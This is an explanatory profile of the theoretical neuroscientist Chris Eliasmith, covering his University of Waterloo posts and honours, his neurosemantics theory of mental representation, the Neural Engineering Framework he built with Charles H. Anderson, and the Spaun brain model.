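# Chris Eliasmith: from philosophy of mind to theoretical neuroscience at Waterloo

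## Education, university posts and honours

Chris Eliasmith is a philosopher, engineer and theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada. He is best known for Spaun, a computer model of the brain that his group published in 2012, and for the Neural Engineering Framework, the mathematical method used to build it, which he developed with the neuroscientist Charles H. Anderson. He has also written on how a brain state can be about something, an older philosophical question, and co-founded Applied Brain Research, which designs low-power chips.

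All of this work starts from the neuron, a cell that takes in signals from other cells and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends out a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along the cell's fibre to other neurons. A cell's spikes are all much alike, so most of the information must lie in their number and timing. A mental representation is a state of the mind or brain that stands for something, such as an object in view or the direction an arm is about to move. It is not obvious how spikes could stand for a coffee cup, and Eliasmith has spent most of his career on some version of that problem.

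His field, theoretical neuroscience, uses mathematics and simulation to explain how nervous systems work. The University of Waterloo's *Research* page lists information theory, signal processing and control theory (the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired behaviour) among the field's tools. Eliasmith first trained as an engineer, and engineers routinely learn these subjects.

### Degrees and first post

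Eliasmith earned a Bachelor of Applied Science in systems design engineering at Waterloo in 1994, with first-class honours, and a master's degree in philosophy there in 1995. These dates come from his University of Waterloo staff profile, *Chris Eliasmith, PEng*. He completed a doctorate at Washington University in St. Louis in 2000.

Waterloo's profile gives Eliasmith's doctorate as Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology (PNP), while on his lab page, *Chris Eliasmith*, he calls it a PhD in philosophy. Both are right, since the title page of his dissertation, *How Neurons Mean* (2000), lists the Department of Philosophy and, below it, the PNP programme. (The lab page's publication list mistakenly describes the dissertation as a master's thesis.) His training combined philosophy and neuroscience, with the philosopher William Bechtel as his adviser and Anderson as, in his description, his mentor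 in computational neuroscience.

Waterloo had hired Eliasmith before he received his degree. On that title page, from May 2000, he is already an assistant professor there, the usual entry rank for a permanent academic career in North America, though his email address is still a Washington University one. The page doesn't show when he started work, and new professors sometimes put off their first term, often to do postdoctoral research.

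His promotions are also hard to date. By 17 February 2015, Waterloo was calling him "Professor" in its notice *Professor Chris Eliasmith wins NSERC Polanyi Award* (2015). If that was his rank and not a courtesy title, he had risen from assistant to associate to full professor in under fifteen years.

### Two departments and a half

Eliasmith holds a joint appointment at Waterloo in Philosophy, in the Faculty of Arts, and Systems Design Engineering, in the Faculty of Engineering. The two departments share his professorship, so he answers to administrators in both faculties. He also has a cross-appointment in Computer Science, a looser affiliation that typically lets a professor supervise a department's students without being based there.

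Eliasmith's teaching also spans disciplines. In recent years he has taught an introduction to cognitive science that students could take as philosophy or psychology, a course on intelligence in machines, humans and other animals, and a course for engineers on simulating neurobiological systems. On his personal page, last updated in November 2018, he wrote that he had supervised students in all three of his departments, as well as in biology and psychology.

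In *Not really a philosopher* (2015), a short essay for Canada's Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences, Eliasmith wrote that he isn't really an engineer, neuroscientist, computer scientist or psychologist either, only someone who wants to know how the brain works at every level of description. He sees disciplines as a way of governing and sorting academics. Ignoring them caused him mostly administrative problems. He had to win over several deans and department chairs, he had no single faculty to belong to, and the people who evaluated him counted the same contributions very differently. The last problem is probably the most serious for a young professor, because tenure and promotion depend on those evaluations. He wrote that his own appointment had been a "special case" from the beginning.

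"Ignoring disciplines has actually paid off in my case," Eliasmith wrote, citing the Polanyi Award, a national science prize he had just won. He thought he was probably the first philosopher to receive it. He was impressed that the panel had chosen a result regardless of its discipline, which had not been his experience for much of his career. He argued that universities could organise research around problems, such as global warming or the brain, so that special cases like his would become normal.

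Eliasmith is a good witness to the headaches. The argument for reorganising universities is weaker, because it rests largely on one prize and on his own account of a special arrangement that worked out for him. People whose appointments across two departments failed might describe the difficulties differently, or might want the reform even more. Waterloo also found a way to employ him with its ordinary departments.

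### The Canada Research Chair

A Canada Research Chair is a federally funded research professorship. The holder stays on the staff of a university, and the money is meant to give them time for research and for training students. According to Western News' *Four scholars named among nation's elite* (2017), a Tier 1 chair brought C$200,000 a year for seven years and went to researchers with a reputation as world leaders, while a Tier 2 chair brought C$100,000 a year for five years and went to "exceptional and emerging" researchers. The University of Guelph, describing its own chairs, adds that a Tier 2 chair can be renewed only once and that the institution receives the money.

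In May 2017, Eliasmith advanced from a Tier 2 to a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in theoretical neuroscience, worth $1.4 million over seven years, according to the University of Waterloo's *Over $4.2 million in federal funding for engineering researchers* (2017). He also received $69,965 from the Canada Foundation for Innovation for computers and robots to use in large-scale neural simulation.

The start date of the Tier 2 chair is less certain. He held a Canada Research Chair by February 2015, when Waterloo announced the Polanyi Award. If the chair was always limited to two five-year terms and he held it without a break, he received it between about 2007 and February 2015.

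The government has almost certainly renewed Eliasmith's chair. A seven-year term starting in spring 2017 would have ended in spring 2024, but he still described himself as the chair's holder that October in a job advertisement, *Postdoc Available in Theoretical Neuroscience* (2024), and Waterloo listed him as a Tier 1 chair in 2026.

### The Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience

Waterloo's Senate approved the Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience in October 2006. The University of Waterloo's *About the Centre* gives this date, which is preferable to the 2007 or 2008 found on some secondary websites. The psychologist Britt Anderson, who succeeded Eliasmith as director, also gives 2006 as the founding year in *A report on the Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience* (2023). According to Anderson, it was Canada's first research institute for theoretical neuroscience.

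The Centre is more a meeting place with a small budget than a large laboratory. In May 2023 it had eighteen members from five of the university's six faculties. Seven of them, one retired, were core members, who run the Centre and teach its main courses. The other eleven were affiliates, typically experimenters whose data a theorist can use or modellers from neighbouring fields. Twenty-three graduate students and three postdoctoral researchers worked in its shared rooms, where a psychology student might sit next to an engineer.

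The Centre also runs a seminar series and an annual public event called Brain Day, with four invited speakers: a philosopher of mind, an experimental neuroscientist, a psychologist or cognitive neuroscientist, and a computational neuroscientist. The first speakers, in 2007, included Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and Bechtel, Eliasmith's old adviser. Each summer 25 to 30 people attend a two-week school on Nengo, the software that Eliasmith's group uses to build brain models, and organisers turn away more than half of those who apply. The formal teaching programme is much smaller. Students can add a graduate diploma in theoretical neuroscience to a master's degree or doctorate. Four had done so between 2018 and the 2023 report, and six more were working towards it.

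Very little of the Centre's money comes from the university. The Provost's office gave $75,000 at the start and $25,000 in each of 2011, 2012 and 2013. By 2023 the members were spending about $20,000 a year from their research funds to bring in speakers. The six active core members had received more than $800,000 in grants of their own in the previous year. Eliasmith told Anderson that the Centre had drawn collaborators and students from around the world to his group, and that it showed funders the university was committed to his area.

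Anderson was arguing for the Centre's renewal, and parts of the report read that way. Anderson's evidence for the Centre's standing includes a Google search for "theoretical neuroscience Canada" that listed it first. The membership lists and budget figures are better evidence than the phrase "world class".

Eliasmith heads the Computational Neuroscience Research Group, the laboratory that built Spaun. It is one of several laboratories in the Centre, where other professors run their own programmes on subjects as far from his as face perception and the mathematics of epilepsy. Eliasmith was the Centre's director when he updated his personal page in November 2018, but Anderson held the post by May 2023. Waterloo now gives Eliasmith the title "Founding Director".

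### Honours

Eliasmith's most prominent prize is the John C. Polanyi Award, which he received in 2015 from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), the main federal funder of research in those fields. NSERC gives the award each year to one person or team whose research in Canada has led to a recent outstanding advance in the natural sciences or engineering. Canada's Governor General, David Johnston, presented Eliasmith's award at Rideau Hall, his official residence in Ottawa.

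The full citation reads "For research in theoretical neuroscience." The accompanying NSERC profile, *Simulated brain signals next evolution in human brain research*, is more specific and is nearly all about Spaun. NSERC credited the model with human-like accuracy, mistakes and response times, and suggested that the work could lead to better treatments for brain trauma and Alzheimer's disease.

Readers can check the first of these claims against experiments. The second was a hope expressed by a press office. Awards of this kind are good evidence that a panel of scientists thought the work important in 2015, but poor evidence that brains work the way Eliasmith's models do, since a panel can rightly admire an engineering achievement while the theory of the brain behind it is still unsettled.

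His philosophy department profile, *Chris Eliasmith*, lists two other honours without dates. One is membership of the College of New Scholars of the Royal Society of Canada, the country's national academy. The College is for people earlier in their careers and is separate from the Society's fellowship, so membership does not make him a Fellow of the Society. He was a member by November 2018, when he listed the honour on his personal page. The other is a fellowship of the Cognitive Science Society, an international association for research on the mind. Anderson counted two such fellows among the Centre's faculty in May 2023 without naming them. If Eliasmith was one of them, he had been elected by then.

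### His position in late 2026

Waterloo's web pages are partly out of date, and anyone relying on just one of them would get at least one of his current posts wrong. The philosophy profile and a second departmental profile, also titled *Chris Eliasmith*, still list him as director of the Centre. The lab page lists a 2013 book as forthcoming, directly above a list of publications that runs to 2021. The Centre's home page, *Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience*, describes it as "recently established", though the Centre is now twenty years old and the page's events include a Brain Day in April 2026.

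The more recent entries all list Eliasmith as holding a Canada Research Chair. The University of Waterloo's short staff listing, *Chris Eliasmith*, described him as a professor and Tier 1 Canada Research Chair, on sabbatical until 30 April 2026. In June, after the leave had ended, the philosophy department still included him in its list of chairholders, *Canada Research Chair in Theoretical Neuroscience*. A speaker biography from the Toronto innovation centre MaRS, *Chris Eliasmith*, online that month, gives the same chair and professorship and adds that he is chief technology officer of Applied Brain Research.

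Eliasmith seems to have returned from sabbatical to his previous posts as professor in two departments, holder of the chair, and head of his research group, with Anderson in charge of the Centre. Before his sabbatical, the group had already begun its next large project, a new version of Spaun. He advertised for a researcher to help build it in 2024, and a second advertisement for the same work, posted on World Wide, had a deadline of 26 September 2025.

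## Philosophical work: how neurons can mean something

As a doctoral student in St. Louis, Eliasmith joined a dispute over what a model of the mind should look like. Of the two main camps in cognitive science at the time, symbolicists treated thinking as manipulating symbols by rules, as a computer program does, while connectionists treated it as the activity of networks of simple units that loosely resemble neurons. A newer group, the dynamicists, wanted to replace both approaches. Their best-known advocate, the philosopher Tim van Gelder, argued that the mind changes continuously according to differential equations, and that it is so closely tied to the body and its surroundings that it doesn't need representations. His favourite example was the Watt governor, which steadies a steam engine without symbols or rules. As the engine speeds up, the governor's spinning arms swing outwards and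 partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down.

In *The third contender*, Eliasmith (1996) agreed with dynamicists that thinking happens in time and that a good model has to reflect this. But he denied that they had a new paradigm, mainly because much of their work consisted of metaphors. If someone says that an atom is like the solar system, the listener has to guess which features carry over, and may wrongly guess that electrons orbit as planets do. A model has an explicit counterpart for each important feature of the system it describes. Clinical psychologists had borrowed the mathematical term "chaos" to describe overwhelming anxiety, creativity and destructiveness, but nobody can calculate a prediction from such a metaphor.

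Dynamicists also wanted to use only a few variables, to keep the equations manageable, while treating the brain, the body and the environment as one system. These aims are hard to combine because the brain alone has about a trillion connections, by the figure Eliasmith used. A modeller who lumps these into a few "collective" variables can no longer say what each variable measures. Keeping them all would require finding a starting value for each, and no one could interpret the resulting path through a trillion-dimensional space.

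Eliasmith then examined three models that dynamicists admired. Steven Robertson's group, which studied the spontaneous movements of newborn babies, had no finished model. Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman had a detailed model of smell in rabbits, but it was built much like a connectionist network, and they said it supported connectionism. James Townsend's model of motivation was truly dynamicist, but its parameters had to be chosen anew for each task, so a good fit was weak evidence for it. A year later, *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* (Eliasmith, 1997) argued that neither the Watt governor nor Townsend's model could serve the purpose for which van Gelder had used it.

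His comparison of dynamicists with behaviourists, who also did without representations and failed, is less convincing, because dynamicists, unlike behaviourists, are willing to look inside the head. Zednik also points out in *The Varieties of Dynamicism* that dynamicists frequently disagree about representation, so the criticism applies to fewer of them than it seemed to. Neither point answers the complaint about variables, which applies to anyone who builds models of the mind, including Eliasmith.

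### Three theories of meaning

If minds use representations, someone has to explain how a pattern of spikes can be about anything. In his dissertation, Eliasmith called this the problem of neurosemantics. His adviser, Bechtel, and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jesse Prinz formed the core of his committee. Anderson and the neuroscientist David Van Essen also sat on it. Eliasmith also founded the online Dictionary of Philosophy of Mind.

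Eliasmith thought many philosophers were wrong to start with language when studying meaning, because only one species in millions has language and it is probably the most complicated case. Bees and monkeys also signal to each other about their surroundings. People who grew up without a language and learned one later can recall events from before they had words. Scientists also have much better descriptions of neurons than of words.

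Eliasmith sorted the existing theories into three kinds. On a causal theory, a representation is about whatever causes it, so "dog" thoughts are about dogs because dogs set them off. This makes error hard to explain. If a cat sometimes sets off the same state, then the state is about dogs or cats, and applying it to a cat isn't a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that cats set off the state only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Eliasmith objected that this redescribes the problem, because Fodor didn't say what makes one link depend on the other.

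Fred Dretske, another causal theorist, argued that the state represented dogs because evolution or learning had given it that function. But that history includes mistakes too, and Dretske had no clear rule for separating them from the correct cases while the state was still acquiring its function. Eliasmith also doubted that meaning could depend so much on history. If someone generated artificial neural networks at random until one matched a trained network weight for weight, the two would behave identically, so it would be odd to say that only the trained one has states with meaning.

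Conceptual role theorists, such as Gilbert Harman and Brian Loar, held that meaning comes from the inferences a state supports. "Dog" means dog because people infer from it that something is furry and has four legs. The theory explains how "the morning star" and "the evening star" can differ in meaning although both refer to Venus. But it doesn't connect meaning to the world, so it can't explain why someone is wrong to point at a different liquid and say "water". Fodor and Ernest Lepore also objected that if all inferences count, two people who know different things about poodles mean different things by "poodle", and even by "two", because each concept gets its meaning from its links to all the others.

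Two-factor theorists, including Ned Block and Hartry Field, explained meaning by combining causes with conceptual roles. Fodor and Lepore asked what kept the two together. A single state might have the inferences that go with the false sentence "4 is a prime number" and the truth conditions of "water is wet". Eliasmith called this the alignment problem. He thought two-factor theories were nearly right but needed one underlying process that accounts for both the causes and the inferences.

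The poodle objection also applies to his own theory. He replied that two people's meanings can be the same to a degree, depending on how far they ascribe the same properties to things, just as their noses are the same body part despite differing in shape. This is sensible, but it requires a way to tell when two people ascribe the same property, which is close to what Fodor and Lepore were originally asking.

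### From spikes to dogs

In a standard experiment, a neuroscientist shows an animal a stimulus and records how a neuron responds. This gives p(r|s), the probability of a response r given a stimulus s. The animal has the opposite problem, because it has only the spikes and must work out what is in front of it. Eliasmith therefore wanted researchers to look at p(s|r), the probability of the stimulus given the response. Bayes' rule connects the two:

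p(s|r) = p(r|s) × p(s) / p(r)

He illustrated the difference with recordings that Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek had made from a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly. Plotting the best guess at the number of spikes for each velocity gives a curve that flattens at both ends. The relation is much simpler when one starts from the number of spikes, which is the information the fly has, and plots the best guess at the velocity. That graph is nearly a straight line.

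The theory has three main parts: the vehicle, the referent and the representational content. The vehicle is the physical thing that represents, either a single neuron or a group of them. The referent is the thing in the world that the vehicle is about on a particular occasion. Eliasmith used "representational content" for the properties that a vehicle ascribes to its referent, which is stricter than the loose sense of what a representation is about.

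Statistical dependence connects these parts. Two events A and B are dependent if they occur together more or less often than they would by chance, so that P(A,B) differs from P(A) × P(B). Every vehicle depends a little on many things. According to Eliasmith's statistical dependence hypothesis, the causes that matter to a vehicle's content are those on which its responses depend most strongly across all stimulus conditions, such as different distances and lighting. Under a companion rule, the vehicle's referent is the cause on which its responses depend most strongly in the current conditions.

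Dependence alone would give some silly answers. If two people watch the same cat, the activity in one brain may track the activity in the other more closely than it tracks the cat. Eliasmith therefore required energy to pass between the vehicle and the referent, as it does when light travels from the cat to the eye. Dependence could also imply that brains mostly represent themselves, since a neuron probably depends most strongly on its neighbours. To prevent this, he ruled out any referent whose dependence with the vehicle comes from a computation within the nervous system. This works, but it looks like a rule chosen to get the right answer. A theory of meaning ought to explain why thoughts are about the world, and much of the explanation here consists of ruling out the alternative.

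Content also depends on use. Suppose a neural state occurs whenever something blue is in view, but the animal never uses it to pick out blue things. An experimenter could use that state to detect blue, but it wouldn't mean "blue" to the animal. What other neurons compute from a vehicle is therefore part of its content, which is how conceptual role enters the theory. Eliasmith answers the alignment problem by using the same mathematics to describe how the world drives a neuron and how other neurons use its output.

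His longest example follows a person watching a dog run through a field. Light from the scene strikes the cones, the colour-sensitive cells of the retina, whose content is something like the rate at which photons arrive. The person couldn't see the dog without the cones, but they aren't "dog detectors", because their responses depend on light from any source. In the first visual area of the cortex, the responses of many neurons depend most strongly on features such as an edge at a certain angle and place. Further on, the responses depend less and less on where the object is. Near the end of the pathway, some neurons respond to an object whatever its orientation, and Eliasmith thought a group of cells there might have the content "a dog with such and such features". He called his proposals about these higher areas, where the more interesting meanings are found, "very unrefined guesses". The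 details near the eye are much firmer.

### When a cat sets off a "dog" state

Suppose a cat runs past at dusk and sets off the person's "dog" state. The cat is the referent because the state depends most strongly on it under these conditions, but the content is still "dog" because the state depends most strongly on dogs across all conditions. The person has misrepresented a cat as a dog, and Eliasmith could say so without appealing to evolution. The fly can make the same kind of error when lights flashing in quick succession make its motion neuron respond although nothing is moving.

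One objection is that the state might instead be about dogs or this cat. Eliasmith replied that, across all conditions, the person's "cat" state correlates with this cat. The state also can't be about dogs or cats at dusk, because "at dusk" already specifies a condition and so can't hold across all of them. He admitted that much depends on what counts as a condition and what counts as a property of the animal, and proposed relying on the distinctions that biologists and experimental psychologists already make.

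Photons posed a similar problem, because a "dog" state seems to depend as strongly on the light from the dog as on the dog itself. Eliasmith argued that the dog is the simpler choice, that people also hear and smell dogs, and that they infer properties such as viciousness, which make no sense for photons. These are good reasons for a scientist to choose the dog as the referent, but they are less obviously reasons why the state itself is about the dog. Relying on them also weakens his claim that researchers can discover what a neural state refers to by measuring dependence.

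The philosopher Ruth Millikan had pointed out that mistakes may be more common than correct representations. A bird that treats many harmless things as cats will waste some effort, but it may live longer. In an invented example, a bird has 10,000 encounters, 100 of them with cats. Its "cat" state occurs in 90% of the encounters with cats (90) and 30% of the others (2,970). About 97% of its alarms are false, but an alarm still nearly triples the probability that a cat is there, from 1% to 2.9%. The state therefore has a stronger statistical dependence with cats than with non-cats. In an appendix, Eliasmith proved that this holds whenever a cat is more likely than a non-cat to set off the state, however rare cats are.

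The formula in that appendix leads to a different problem. It divides the probability of the state when a cat is present by the state's overall probability. Suppose half the cats are large, and the bird reacts to 95% of the large ones and 85% of the small ones. The dependence is then stronger for large cats than for cats in general, so the state would be about large cats, and a small cat would set it off by mistake. Eliasmith also gave a formula for mutual information averaged over all possible outcomes, which gives a higher value for cats in general, so what the bird's state means depends on which formula one uses.

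Things that don't exist are even harder for the theory to handle. In Eliasmith's theory, a referent must exchange energy with the vehicle, so he concluded that a "unicorn" representation refers to pictures and other depictions of unicorns. A hallucinated dog also has a referent, which is whatever in the world caused the hallucination, though the representation badly misdescribes it. He accepted this because he thought that philosophers' usual notion of reference fails when there is nothing to refer to. But someone who says that unicorns have horns doesn't seem to be talking about pictures, and readers who share that intuition will think he has changed the subject.

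### Beyond metaphors

In *Moving Beyond Metaphors*, Eliasmith (2003) extended his criticism of metaphor to all three camps. He argued that symbolicists think of the mind as a computer, dynamicists think of it as a Watt governor, and connectionists think of it as a brain but build networks whose units barely resemble real neurons. Such comparisons can be useful for a time. Physicists learned a lot by treating light as a wave or as a particle, but neither picture accounts for all of light's behavior.

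He thought the computer metaphor had also caused researchers to miss some useful mathematics. In the 1940s, engineers described a control system, such as the Watt governor, only by its inputs and outputs, much as behaviourists described people. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman and others began to include variables for the system's internal state. Psychologists were starting to study internal mental processes at about the same time, but they thought of the mind as a computer and took little notice of the new control theory.

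Eliasmith proposed to describe the mind directly, as the activity of a physical system that processes information and changes over time. He combined the newer control theory with information theory and neuroscience in what he called R&D theory, for representation and dynamics, now known as the Neural Engineering Framework. Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does, usually by its inputs and outputs. From this theory, Eliasmith concluded that timing matters too. For example, a system that takes an hour to work out where a ball will land can't catch it, even if the answer is correct.

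One of his arguments against connectionism has held up poorly, at least as a forecast about engineering. He wrote that connecting ten billion nodes and training them "will probably not result in much", but today's large language models are very large trained networks, and they can do a great deal. His narrower point about explaining the brain holds up better. Training a network to see doesn't test, for example, the proposal that the visual system works like a Kalman filter, a procedure for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. With his method, researchers could work out the connections that such a filter would need and compare the resulting network with real neurons.

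Eliasmith conceded that this framework still needed a theory of meaning, and he described the one in his dissertation as preliminary. He had used arguments to find faults in other theories and to show that a unified one was possible, but he couldn't use them to work out which groups of neurons act as vehicles or what the brain computes with them. A control system that behaves like an animal may also work quite differently inside, so he thought researchers had to build the detailed model, neuron by neuron, and check it against the brain. His examples in 2003 included balance, eye movements, working memory and lamprey swimming, and he acknowledged that he had not yet shown that the method could handle anything much more complex.

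## Work with Charles H. Anderson, and the Spaun brain model

Eliasmith developed this method with Charles H. Anderson, who had come to neuroscience from physics. Anderson earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1962 and spent about 25 years at the laboratories of RCA, an American electronics company, where he worked on flat television screens. According to the University of Waterloo's *Charles H. Anderson*, he received 24 patents and invented a spectrometer for very high-frequency sound. He then moved to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, where he assembled an image system for a Mars rover. From 1992 to 2007 he was on the faculty of Washington University in St. Louis.

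Before he moved to St. Louis, Anderson had begun publishing on vision with David Van Essen, who later sat on Eliasmith's dissertation committee. The papers listed on Washington University's page *Charles Anderson, PhD* include one from 1987 on "shifter circuits" in the visual system and a 1993 model of attention in which the brain reroutes visual information. After his doctorate, Eliasmith stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher at the university's medical school, where Anderson worked, then started at Waterloo in 2001. MIT Press published his book with Anderson, *Neural Engineering*, in 2003.

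It is hard to tell what Eliasmith and Anderson each contributed to the NEF. In *Nengo* (2014), a later paper from the Waterloo lab, Bekolay, Bergstra and colleagues wrote only that Eliasmith "co-created the NEF with Charles Anderson". Judging by their careers, Anderson brought long experience with signals, images and the visual system, while Eliasmith brought control theory from his engineering degree and the philosophical question of what makes something a representation. Both drew heavily on other people's work, as Eliasmith acknowledged in *Neural Engineering* (2003), an article that shares the book's title.

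### The Neural Engineering Framework

One of the results they built on came from Apostolos Georgopoulos, who recorded from neurons in a monkey's motor cortex. Each neuron had a preferred direction of arm movement. Eliasmith explains in *Neurocomputational models* that Georgopoulos multiplied each neuron's firing rate by its preferred direction, added up the results and got a good prediction of where the arm would go, which no single neuron gave.

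The Neural Engineering Framework (NEF) generalises this idea in three principles: representation, transformation and dynamics. For representation, suppose that a group of neurons stands for a quantity x, either a single number or a list of numbers (a vector). Neuron i fires at the rate

a_i(x) = G_i[α_i e_i·x + J_i]

The encoder e_i is the direction in which x has to change to excite the neuron most. The gain α_i sets how sensitive the neuron is, J_i is a constant background current, and G_i converts the total current into a firing rate. G_i is not a straight line, because a neuron is silent below its threshold and can only fire so fast. Recovering x from the firing rates takes nothing more than a weighted sum:

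estimate of x = Σ a_i(x) d_i

The weights d_i are called decoders. A modeller finds them by least squares, taking many sample values of x and choosing the decoders that minimise the average squared difference between x and its estimate. The error falls in proportion to one over the number of neurons, so two neurons usually give a poor estimate and thirty a good one. When the model uses spikes instead of rates, the modeller replaces each spike with the brief current it causes in the receiving cell, then adds up the currents, weighted by the same decoders.

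For transformation, the modeller keeps the same neurons and solves for different decoders, which give some function f(x) instead of x. These decoders also fix the connections. If d_i^f is the decoder that neuron i uses for f, then the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next group is

w_ji = α_j e_j·d_i^f

A modeller can therefore calculate the connections without training the network. The formula also saves computer memory. Two groups of 1,000 neurons have a million possible connections between them, but if each group represents a single number, 1,000 decoders and 1,000 encoders (with their gains) are enough to specify every weight.

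In *An introduction to brain building*, a draft chapter of his next book, Eliasmith calls decoders theoretical constructs. A brain has only the connection weights, and the decoders help scientists understand what those weights do.

The dynamics principle covers quantities that change over time. Control engineers often describe a system with the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where u is the input, A says how the present state affects the change, and B says how the input does. Neurons can't follow this equation directly, because the current from each spike fades over a time τ, the synapse's time constant. A group of neurons that receives its own output multiplied by A′, and the input multiplied by B′, behaves like this:

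τ dx/dt = −x + A′x + B′u

Setting A′ = τA + I and B′ = τB cancels the −x and gives back the engineer's equation. Here I is the identity matrix, or 1 if x is a single number. Anything engineers know about controlling such systems then applies to the neurons too.

A made-up pair of neurons illustrates all three principles. One fires at 100·max(0, x) spikes per second and the other at 100·max(0, −x), so the first responds only to positive values of x and the second only to negative ones. If x is −0.5, they fire at 0 and 50 spikes per second. Decoders of 0.01 and −0.01 turn these rates into −0.5, which is x. Decoders of 0.01 and 0.01 turn the same rates into 0.5, which is |x|. No decoders would give x², because the graph of any weighted sum of these two firing rates is a pair of straight lines meeting at zero. Modelling a curve requires neurons with more varied responses.

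The pair can also feed its estimate of x back to itself, with τ = 0.1 seconds. An integrator, which adds up its input over time, has A = 0 and B = 1, so the feedback has to be 1 and the input weight 0.1. An input of 0.5 lasting one second raises x from 0 to 0.5, and x stays there when the input stops, which gives the pair a simple memory. If the feedback were only 0.9, A would be −1, and the stored value would fade to about 37% after one second.

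An integrator used alone as a memory adds each new item to the old one, but a person who hears "cat" and then "dog" doesn't remember the sum of the two. Eliasmith's solution is to add a second signal that sets A. Zero holds the memory, and a negative value erases it.

He compares the NEF to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a particular chip. The modeller has to supply a hypothesis about what a brain area computes, and then uses the NEF to work out how neurons could compute it. This makes the NEF useful for a very wide range of models, including those of the barn owl's hearing and the rat's sense of where it is. It also means a modeller can use the NEF to build a wrong theory of the brain as easily as a right one.

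The University of Waterloo lab's website quotes favourable passages from reviews of the book. Mark Humphries, of the University of Sheffield, thought the authors had shown that their general framework was useful. Michael Paulin, a zoologist at the University of Otago, welcomed people who build things that work and contrasted them with the field's "unconstrained speculation". Allen Selverston, of the University of California, San Diego, called the book a superb textbook, "but only for anyone with an extensive background in mathematics". The lab chose these passages, so they are a poor guide to the reviewers' doubts.

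### From the framework to Spaun

To model thinking, Eliasmith also needed a proposal about what the brain computes. He set out his proposal, the Semantic Pointer Architecture (SPA), in *How to Build a Brain* (2013). According to Popular Science's *Meet Spaun, The Most Complex Simulated Brain Ever*, he was writing the book when it occurred to him to demonstrate its ideas, and Spaun was the demonstration.

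A semantic pointer is a compressed vector representation. Spaun's visual system, for example, reduces a picture of 784 pixels to a vector of 50 numbers. This vector is "semantic" because similar pictures give similar vectors, and a "pointer" because, like a pointer in computer science, it is a small stand-in that other parts of the system can store and pass around. To store a list, the model binds each item to its position and adds up the results, so the list 2, 7 becomes TWO ⊗ P1 + SEVEN ⊗ P2, where ⊗ is circular convolution, an operation that combines two vectors into a third of the same length. Undoing the binding with P2 gives a noisy version of SEVEN, which the model cleans up by comparing it with the vectors it has stored. A model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, selects the next action and directs the flow of information between the other parts.

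Eliasmith built Spaun with Terrence Stewart, Xuan Choo, Trevor Bekolay, Travis DeWolf, Yichuan Tang and Daniel Rasmussen, all at Waterloo's Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience. Several had already modelled parts of it. Choo had worked with Eliasmith on memory for lists, DeWolf on controlling movement, Rasmussen on reasoning from patterns, and Stewart and Bekolay on choosing actions. They combined the parts in Nengo, which translates a description of groups of neurons and functions into individual neurons and connection weights.

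Eliasmith and six co-authors described Spaun in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, published in *Science* in 2012. Spaun has 2.5 million spiking neurons, a fixed eye that sees images of 28 by 28 pixels, and a simulated arm that writes its answers. The letter A and a number indicate which of eight tasks to do. It can copy a digit in the handwriting it was shown, or recognise the digit and write it in its own hand. It can learn by trial and error which of three options brings the most reward, repeat a list, count up from a number, and answer questions such as which digit came second in a list. It can also complete two kinds of pattern. In one, it is shown that 0014 becomes 14 and 0094 becomes 94, and has to work out what 0074 becomes. The other resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. After 1, 11, 111 and then 4, 44, 444, the model sees 5, 55 and should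 write 555.

Spaun scored 88% on these Raven-like problems, compared with an average of 89% for people and 13% expected by chance. The human and Spaun scores are less comparable than they look, because the human figure comes from the five of Raven's 36 matrices that can be solved by finding a single kind of rule, and people worked on the original shapes while Spaun saw digits. The team also adjusted Spaun's score to match the human test. The result shows that the model can extract a rule from a few examples, which is impressive for spiking neurons, but it doesn't mean Spaun has anything like a human IQ.

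The list-memory results are more informative because they compare Spaun's pattern of mistakes with that of people. Both remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle. The team ran 40 versions of the model, each with randomly chosen neuron properties, to imitate a group of volunteers. Of 22 average human scores, 17 fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals.

Spaun took 2.5 hours on a large cluster to simulate one second, according to Mundy's *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, a thesis about running the model on specialised hardware. Science News' *Simulated brain mimics human quirks* gives two hours. Each symbol is shown for 0.3 simulated seconds, so presenting a seven-digit list, with its task code and brackets, would have taken about nine hours at the slower rate.

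A second version of Spaun has 20 billion connections and performs 12 tasks. *Spaun 2.0*, the Waterloo doctoral thesis about it, puts the number of neurons at 6.6 million, while Eliasmith (2023) gave 6.3 million in his talk *How to build a brain*. The model can sort colour images into a thousand categories, adjust its arm movements to an unfamiliar weight, and follow instructions with several steps. In one demonstration, it was shown 1 changing to 3 and 2 changing to 4, and inferred that the rule was to add two. It then reported that the second digit of another list was 7, applied the rule to the whole list, and wrote 6, 9, 4.

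### The largest functional brain model?

The University of Waterloo's *Waterloo researchers build giant brain* (2012) announced Spaun as "the world's largest simulation of a functioning brain". This description is easy to misread, because Spaun was never the largest brain simulation by number of neurons. Eliasmith's own *Science* paper cites one with a billion neurons and another with 100 billion. Popular Science's *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Create Super-Detailed Model Of 1 Second* reported that Japan's K computer simulated 1.73 billion neurons. That is nearly 700 times as many as the original Spaun had.

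Eliasmith's claim depends on the word "functional". The huge simulations produced brain-like activity but didn't see a question and write down an answer. Artificial neural networks do perform tasks, and he acknowledged in 2023 that a system like ChatGPT, with 175 billion connections, was far bigger than Spaun. But those networks don't use spiking neurons, and nobody designed their parts to correspond to brain areas. Eliasmith's claim for Spaun therefore rests on its combination of spiking neurons, a layout based on the brain, and a variety of behaviour.

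This is a reasonable category, and people outside Waterloo took it seriously. Eugene Izhikevich, who had worked on the 100-billion-neuron simulation, told *Nature* that the race would now be for functions and animal-like behaviour, and that "so far, Spaun is the winner." dj_tla's Slashdot post *Spaun* reproduces his remarks.

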